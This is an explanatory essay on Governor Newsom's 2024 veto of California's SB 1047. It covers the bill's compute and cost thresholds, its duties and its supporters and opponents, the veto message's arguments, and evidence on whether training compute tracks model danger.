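# Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and its criticism of AI rules based on model size

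## What SB 1047 would have required and how it came to be vetoed

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of where or how people used them.

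SB 1047 was a size-based rule, meaning one that applies once the computing power or money spent on training a model passes a set amount. A use-based rule applies based on what a system does, such as screening job applicants or helping to decide on medical treatment. Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which also uses computing power as the first test of whom it covers.

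### Training compute

The models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The most capable are often called frontier models. A foundation model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts using enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

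training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold SB 1047 set.

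"Size" in this debate therefore means the amount of computation used to train a model. A model with half as many parameters requires the same amount if its developer trains it on twice as much text. A developer can also calculate this amount in advance, which mattered for SB 1047 because many of its duties began before training.

### Covered models

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably estimate that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

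The two conditions coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If computing gets cheaper, the cost condition becomes the stricter one. At half that price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before any duty applied.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Below that level of compute, the result could be a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over derivatives too. Oddly, the definition covered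 fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it excluded copies fine-tuned for less.

The fine-tuning rule would have applied only when the model being fine-tuned was a covered model. The bill would not have covered a specialised model built on a smaller base model unless the specialised model's own training crossed the main threshold.

### Critical harm

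The duties all referred to a short list of disasters, which the California Legislature called critical harms. A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The list had four entries:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
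- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from larger software to which the model had not materially contributed. Its list of harms did not cover biased hiring tools or leaked medical files.

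### Duties and enforcement

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would apply, and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state Attorney General the full version on request. The shutdown requirement covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so a developer who had released a model openly would not have needed the ability to shut down other people's copies.

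Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. The bill would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights (its parameters), a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting without a user's request. These events counted only if they demonstrably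 raised the risk of a critical harm.

The bill protected employees of covered developers who reported to the state an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even if the model was below the bill's size threshold.

The bill would also have required companies that operated very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and to ask whether they meant to train one. To fall under the definition, a cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

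The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million line, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

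Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, saw this link between liability and the quality of the protocol as one of the bill's main benefits, because it gave companies a reason to write protocols that worked. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pointed out that some developers had no such protocol and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs.

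SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within California's Government Operations Agency to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The board would have had no power to license models. Its seats would have gone to people from the open-source community and the AI industry, experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, two academics, and two members chosen by the Senate Rules Committee. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which depended on money from a later budget.

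### How the thresholds could change

SB 1047 set 10^26 only as the initial figure. It required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The California Legislature directed the agency to target models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The board would then have had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

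The agency could not adjust the $100 million and $10 million cost floors, which changed only with California's consumer price index. It could raise the compute threshold freely, but lowering it would have covered few additional models, because any model that cost less than $100 million to train was still exempt. The agency also could not replace compute with another test, such as how a model scored on a dangerous task or where someone deployed it, unless the Legislature passed another law.

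The duties of covered developers could change much more easily than the definition of who was covered. Anthropic described the protocols as flexible policies whose details were up to each company, and the bill would have required developers to review theirs every year to account for new capabilities and industry practice. The agency would also have issued new guidance each year.

### Passage, supporters and opponents

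Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to the legislative history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, a vote also recorded in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Legislators had amended the text ten times by then.

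The most important amendments came in mid-August. According to Tech Policy Press, they dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. They also adjusted the fine-tuning threshold to protect startups and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

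After these changes, Anthropic went from asking for amendments to giving the bill guarded approval. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic was still concerned about the audit rules and about the Attorney General's remaining power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. The size threshold was not one of its concerns, and Amodei thought it kept the burden on large developers and largely spared smaller ones.

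Most of the industry opposed the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI were against it, while Elon Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness, and that states should not create a patchwork of laws. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.

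Some of Newsom's fellow Democrats also opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to him on 15 August, and two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, sent a longer letter to the Speaker of the Assembly after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the science of testing AI for danger was too immature to support such a restrictive law. They expected the bill to discourage developers from releasing models openly, and thought it would do little against weapons, since a model released in another state would still reach California over the internet. They also wanted lawmakers to address existing misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography, before what they called speculative misuse. They did not object in their letter to using compute to choose whom to regulate. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told KQED that the bill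 was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

The two representatives' fear that AI development would move out of California looks overstated. The bill defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of where its offices were, and was meant to apply to any company doing business in the state. Their point about the weak state of testing is harder to answer. Amodei accepted much the same premise, that ways of reducing AI risk were still research problems, but concluded that a law requiring companies to do the testing would help advance the science.

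In a release from his office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener described SB 1047 as a "light touch" measure that would write into law what the largest AI companies had already agreed to do voluntarily. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, backed it, and Hinton said the risks called for legislation "with real teeth".

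### The veto and the call for outside advice

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to do so without Congress, but he objected to the bill's method. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the text. The Legislature did not override the veto.

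Newsom announced his next steps on AI alongside the veto. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, covering subjects such as deepfakes, watermarking and the use of AI by health insurers. The announcement also named three experts who would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked for an evidence-based analysis of where frontier models and their risks were heading, and promised to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been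 a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and had written in the magazine that the bill would harm American innovation.

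## The veto message's argument, premise by premise

Newsom's letter opens with California's lead in AI and the narrower AI bills he had already signed, and closes with a promise to keep working on the subject. The case against SB 1047 comes in between. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not number his reasons, but they amount to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules should follow the actual risk of a system, whatever it cost and however much computing power went into it.
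2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the large models the bill targeted, or more dangerous.
3. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".
4. The bill does not consider whether people use a system in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
5. The bill applies stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
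6. Rules for such a young technology must be able to adapt, and must rest on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities are heading.

Conclusion: SB 1047 is not the best way to protect the public, so the governor will not sign it.

Newsom presented his first premise as a question, writing that the key issue was whether to set the threshold for regulation by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The rest of the letter makes clear that he favored evaluating actual risks.

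These premises alone don't justify a veto, because a bill can fall short of the best approach and still be better than no law. Newsom also had to believe that waiting for a better bill would do less harm than signing this one and amending it later. He came closest to arguing this when he denied that the state had to "settle for" a bill without enough evidence behind it.

### Too little and too much

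Newsom's premises support two opposite complaints about the bill. Three of them suggest that it covers too little: small models may be just as dangerous, the public may feel safer than it is, and the bill overlooks high-risk uses. The premise that the bill burdens basic functions suggests that it covers too much. Newsom combined both complaints in one sentence, warning about the small models that the bill left alone and then adding that this came at the potential expense of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which is a cost of regulating too much.

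Journalists gave opposite accounts of whether Newsom thought the bill too broad or too narrow. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) reported for Fortune that he thought it too broad and wanted a future bill to cover only high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) traced the "false sense of security" to the bill's omission of smaller, specialised systems. Marginal Revolution's *Newsom vetoes AI bill* (2024) quoted an early news report in which a person familiar with Newsom's thinking said the governor would prefer a framework that covered models of every size.

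Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, to dominate AI. But the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that Newsom's letter had treated the bill's exemption for small models as a fault. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, collected both comments in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the letter.

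Senator Scott Wiener's first objection was also to the inconsistency. In his office's statement, he added that Newsom had called the risks urgent while urging caution.

The two complaints can both be true, however, because size and use are different ways of sorting AI systems. A rule based on one will miss some systems that the other would catch:

| | Low-risk use | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| **Large model** | SB 1047 applies | Both kinds of rule apply |
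| **Small model** | Neither applies | A use-based rule applies |

SB 1047 would have covered a large model that only answers questions about train times, but not a small model that a hospital uses to decide on treatment. Even for a large model in a high-risk use, the bill's duties concerned only critical harms, so developers would not have had to test the model for biased decisions.

A law can therefore cover too much and too little at once. Lawmakers would fix the first fault by exempting some systems and the second by adding others. To fix both, they would have to base the test on use instead of compute, which would amount to a different bill. When the Office of the Governor of California announced the veto, it quoted only the passage about deployment and basic functions, which points towards that change. But it also described the bill as falling short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution",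 which sounds more like a call to cover more systems.

### Small models and high-risk settings

Newsom makes his points about small models and high-risk settings in separate paragraphs. The first is a prediction in which he compares small models with "the models targeted by SB 1047", so he presumably had in mind dangers of the same order as the bill's critical harms. The second is about how people use AI, and it applies to systems of any size.

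Press accounts often merged Newsom's complaint about model size with his complaint about uniform standards. The Wall Street Journal's Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, whom Mowshowitz quotes, explained that smaller models sometimes handle critical decisions involving sensitive data, such as electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones sometimes do low-risk work such as customer service. Newsom did not make this argument, though it is a sensible one. His letter does not link small models to critical decisions, and all three examples are the reporters' own. The law firm Linklaters stayed closer to the letter in *A delicate balance*, which treats the two complaints separately.

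The difference affects what a better law would look like. Suppose a company releases a small model for routine chemistry, and somebody later uses it to make a nerve agent. Neither kind of rule in the table would apply at release, because the model is small and its intended use is low-risk. A use-based law would not solve the problem of dangerous small models unless it also accounted for what a model could do if misused. Conversely, a landlord might use one of the world's largest models to screen tenants. That use involves a critical decision and sensitive data, but it is unrelated to the danger of small models.

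The two claims also need different evidence. The claim that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is a technical one about capabilities, while whether lawmakers should focus more on hiring, medicine and personal data depends largely on which harms they want to prevent.

### Would the bill have given a false sense of security?

Every law leaves something out, so SB 1047's focus on large models does not show that it would have misled anyone. Partial coverage would leave the public worse off than no coverage only if people mistook the law for protection against dangerous AI in general, they or their lawmakers then took fewer precautions against smaller models, and the resulting harm outweighed whatever harm the law prevented among large models. Newsom wrote only that the bill "could" create false security, and gave no evidence for any of these steps.

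The first step is doubtful because few people were following the subject, and people who have barely heard of a law are unlikely to take much comfort from it. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which worked out the wording with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. But Mowshowitz, who reports the figures, accepted the objection that most voters had not thought much about the issue.

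The second step depends mainly on whether lawmakers would have relaxed, since private citizens can do little to protect themselves against a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Wiener had already answered a related charge from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that the bill neglected present harms for hypothetical ones. In an August 2024 letter, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he explained that the Legislature takes up bills one by one and rarely expects any of them to solve a whole problem. It had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine of them, on subjects including deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions.

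Legislators kept working on other AI risks while SB 1047 was pending. This is only partial evidence against complacency, since a law in force might make them more complacent than a bill under debate. Two of the broader proposals died that August, one on labelling AI-generated content and one on discrimination by AI tools in employment. But according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*, they had faced mounting opposition from the technology industry and others, which is a more likely cause than complacency.

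The bill also contained some protection against overconfidence. Its duties would have applied in addition to those in other laws, and its whistleblower rules would have covered models below the threshold. Each developer would also have had to assess, in its annual compliance statement, the risk that its own safety protocol, even if followed, would not prevent a critical harm. But that statement would have gone to the Attorney General, so it would have done little to correct public overconfidence.

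Newsom's argument about false security would also count against laws he signed. AB 2655, which his office listed among that season's achievements, required online platforms with at least a million California users to remove or label deceptive election content. A voter could wrongly conclude that smaller platforms were safe too. The number of users is a better guide to how far a fake video will spread than compute is to how dangerous a model is, but that is an argument about the quality of the threshold, and it doesn't depend on the worry about false security.

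A year later, Newsom's office described the effect of a similar law very differently, announcing SB 53 as a set of guardrails on frontier models that would help "build public trust" (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 also leaves out smaller models. Wiener had made much the same argument for SB 1047 in July 2024. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he warned that a catastrophe could destroy public trust and with it the industry's freedom to experiment. Whether a law produces trust or a false sense of security depends on how well it works for the models it covers.

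This suggests a better version of the objection, that the bill might have created false confidence about the large models themselves. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, said amendments had watered the bill down and that its value was mainly symbolic. Developers would have chosen their own methods, and Lofgren and Eshoo had warned that the science of testing for danger was immature. A company could have followed its protocol, passed its audit and still released a dangerous model. Newsom did not make this argument. Marcus did not treat it as a reason for a veto, and he thought Silicon Valley would take the veto to mean that it could cause chaos without having to fix it.

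The AI researcher Michael Cohen, a supporter of the bill quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested starting with the bigger models and amending the law later to cover more. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for startups. The gap that Newsom criticised was largely a concession to the bill's opponents. Wiener also had startups in mind, and told the investors that he had added the $100 million floor partly to avoid catching them by accident.

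The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*. Opponents had feared that the bill would cover small models, and supporters had gladly promised that it would not, so he thought nobody wanted it rejected for leaving them out. He overstated this, since Newsom's letter rejected the bill on that ground, and some people who worry about small models may have agreed. But his reply does show that the worry about false security is a weak reason for a veto. If small models needed rules, the state could have added them, and the veto left both large and small models without any.

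### Did it regulate "basic functions"?

Opponents had been making similar complaints for months. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) criticised an earlier draft for regulating AI technology broadly instead of focusing on specific high-risk applications. Y Combinator went further and claimed that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as a search algorithm. Wiener replied that the compute and cost thresholds ruled this out. Newsom more carefully limited his claim to the functions of large systems.

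It is still an odd description of the bill. The developer's main duties applied before training began and before the finished model was first used or released, and neither set of duties mentioned particular functions. If a shop had used a released covered model to answer customers' questions about returns, the developer would already have tested the model for critical harms and put safeguards in place. The shop would have had no duties under the bill. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, only developers and the operators of large computing clusters had obligations, apart from a rule against retaliating against whistleblowers, which also bound contractors. If the shop later used the model to write advertisements, the bill would not have required a separate assessment of that use.

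Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions. He wrote that it dealt only with whether a model was safe to release, and that after release the developer was "in the clear". The claim about what happened after release is wrong, because developers would still have had annual reviews, audits and compliance statements, and a duty to report safety incidents. But he was right that none of these restricted what a customer did with the model.

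Newsom's complaint is partly right. A developer that trained a covered model and used it only to sort its own email would have had nearly the same duties as one that sold its model to the public. The bill would have required an assessment before the model was used for any purpose except training, evaluation and legal compliance. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have used it or offered it for anything, even basic functions, so the bill would have kept a harmless service off the market because of something else the model could do.

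Even then, the bill would have considered how a developer deployed the model, though only for its effect on the risk of a critical harm. The ban depended on whether that risk was unreasonable, and a model that runs inside one company behind strict controls is less likely to help a terrorist than one that anybody can download. The testing procedure also had to take safeguards into account where appropriate.

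Supporters argued that duties should attach to the model because a general-purpose model has no fixed function. The model that answers customers' questions about returns can also write computer code or explain chemistry, and a thief who copies its weights can use it for any of these, whatever the rules for customer service. Alexander considered a generous reading of the veto, that the state should regulate end applications rather than models. A legal company that adapts an OpenAI model for paralegal work would then bear most of the responsibility for safety, which may be reasonable. But if al-Qaeda adapts a Meta model for terrorism, he wrote, it is unlikely to comply with California's regulations. For the disasters the bill lists, the developer is often the only party involved that a state can expect to obey the law.

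Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made Newsom's point more accurately than Newsom did. Quoted in the Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047*, he objected that the bill treated "the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky". That description is fair, because the bill's duties would have started before training. Anyone who thinks the danger lies entirely in misuse will find those duties misplaced.

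In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, the American Enterprise Institute defended the veto by likening the bill's liability provisions to penalising carmakers for accidents. The comparison supports the bill at least as much as the veto. Carmakers in the United States must meet federal safety standards before they sell a car, and courts can hold them liable for defects. The brake standards regulate the car whatever its use, even if it is only ever driven to the supermarket. SB 1047 would not have penalised developers for every accident either, since a penalty required a violation of the act. The comparison is weaker on testing, because tests for dangerous AI capabilities were much less reliable than tests for brakes.

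How "stringent" the standards were is partly a matter of opinion. Wiener called them "modest and straightforward." A developer had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps against any it found, as the largest companies had already promised to do at the White House and in Seoul. The bill went beyond a voluntary promise by adding an annual outside audit and a possible ban on release. But in September 2024 the burden on everyday AI products was still hypothetical because, according to the report published by KQED, no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold.

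Use-based rules could well place a heavier burden on basic functions. Mowshowitz argued that a law organised by function would have to regulate each function, including ordinary ones, and would reach the small businesses that SB 1047 left alone. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear and cited an executive order by Newsom that required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. A narrower law could avoid this by listing only a few high-risk uses, though someone would still have to decide whether each product fell under one of them.

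### What Newsom conceded

In the letter, Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments against the bill. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role where AI affected national security. OpenAI had cited national security in arguing that the state should leave regulation to the federal government. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

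Newsom's most important concession was that "safety protocols must be adopted." He also called for proactive guardrails and for severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill's central requirement was that developers of the largest models write, publish and follow a safety protocol. Newsom could answer that he accepted the protocols and objected only to how the bill chose who had to write them, but that would make his complaint about basic functions much weaker. A protocol adopted before any harm occurs has to cover a general-purpose model before anyone knows all the ways people will use it, so it will also apply to a model that ends up doing only simple work.

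Wiener welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd". He argued that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, because the companies' existing commitments were voluntary and unenforceable and Congress was doing little.

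Wiener also told KQED that he had met Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and large technology companies that opposed the bill, but that Newsom's office had not engaged with his while it was in the Legislature. Legislators could have addressed some of Newsom's objections by amending the bill, for instance by adding rules for specialised models or lighter duties for models that a developer used only internally. By the time Newsom sent the letter, the Legislature had finished with the bill, and he could only veto it or let it become law as written.

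## Whether a model's size tracks how dangerous it is

Newsom gave no evidence for his prediction that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 targeted. Researchers and AI companies have since published a good deal of relevant work.

The prediction could mean two different things. One is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, because developers learn to build with far less computing power what would have taken 10^26 operations in 2024. If that is the only problem, lawmakers can keep a size-based rule and update the number. The other possible meaning is that small models are as dangerous as the best models available at the same time. In that case, compute is the wrong thing to measure, and updating the number won't help.

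### The case for compute

Training compute is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is roughly its average error in predicting the next token. Models with lower loss tend to be better at many tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. The link between compute and loss is the firmest part of this argument, because developers can forecast loss from compute before they train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this predictability as the reason compute could serve as a "reasonable proxy" for capability. The link between capability and danger is much less predictable, because no formula gives the loss at which a model becomes able to help someone attack a power grid.

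Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the standard case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They called compute an imperfect proxy and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what safeguards a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed, which a list of known dangerous uses would miss.

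SB 1047 mostly followed this design, since a model's size determined whether its developer had to test it, but not whether the developer could release it. However, some of the bill's heavier duties, such as maintaining a shutdown capability and undergoing an annual audit, applied to every covered model regardless of test results.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI defended using training compute to decide which developers a law covers in their 2025 comments to Newsom's experts, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They pointed out that developers' compute budgets usually differ by factors of ten or more, so most developers know at once whether they are covered. Training compute is also hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it usually gets a weaker model. Direct measures of capability would track danger better, but they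 are harder to define and carry out.

Compute thresholds also spare small firms. In a reply to Newsom the month after the veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A startup that cannot spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run can tell without a lawyer that a threshold of 10^26 operations does not apply to it.

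The higher a compute threshold is relative to the largest existing models, the more companies it exempts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises Heim and Koessler's analysis of three possible thresholds. One above the frontier, which the summary put at 10^26 operations, would catch new models whose abilities are hard to predict. At the frontier, around 10^25, some models may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but could burden developers of harmless models. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act. SB 1047 used 10^26, the most lenient of the three for developers and the most likely to miss dangerous models as better training methods reduce the compute they need.

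### Efficiency

The best-known academic criticism of compute thresholds is computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which appeared two months before the veto. Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so thresholds written into law were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this passage in its review of the problem.

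One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The names give the number of parameters in billions, so Falcon was more than 22 times as large. The gap in compute was much smaller because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, or about five times as many. The comparison is good evidence against judging models by their parameters but weaker evidence against judging them by compute, and a single pair proves little, since Falcon may have been an inefficient model.

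Later research measured the trend across many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test results. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The method can compare two models through a chain of benchmarks even if they never took the same test, so it can track progress over several years. It also involves no assumptions about compute, so it doesn't presuppose that bigger models are better.

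From this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach a given level of capability. They noted that their estimates were higher than those of earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, at their rate and at half of it:

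| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of ten about every 15 months if it drops sixfold a year, and about every 25 months if it drops threefold. At either rate, a fixed threshold loses much of its meaning within a governor's four-year term.

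If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would have improved about fiftyfold between the veto in September 2024 and December 2026. A developer who stayed just below 10^26 operations in late 2026 could then build a model that would have taken about 5 × 10^27 operations at the time of the veto.

The sixfold figure describes general capability, measured by tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and reasoning. The computing power needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. The single scale also leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better at programming than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test involving images.

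### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. According to its technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards compute, so training took about 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. This is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and a third of the EU's. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments, and later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

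R1 would therefore have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds for both compute and cost. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and other experts wrote at Newsom's request, listed R1 as a noteworthy frontier model of March 2025, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train a model of that size on about 520 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

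*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that startups, academics and Chinese companies under American export controls had the strongest reasons to use compute efficiently, and that many of their improvements were freely available. A size-based rule is least likely to cover these developers.

A law meant to cover the world's leading models would have missed DeepSeek's R1 if it used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify them. R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed a few months earlier, in September 2024. But OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger model, o3, by the time DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not show that cheap models had caught up completely. R1 was also not small in the everyday sense, since very few organisations could have trained it.

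### Compute spent after training

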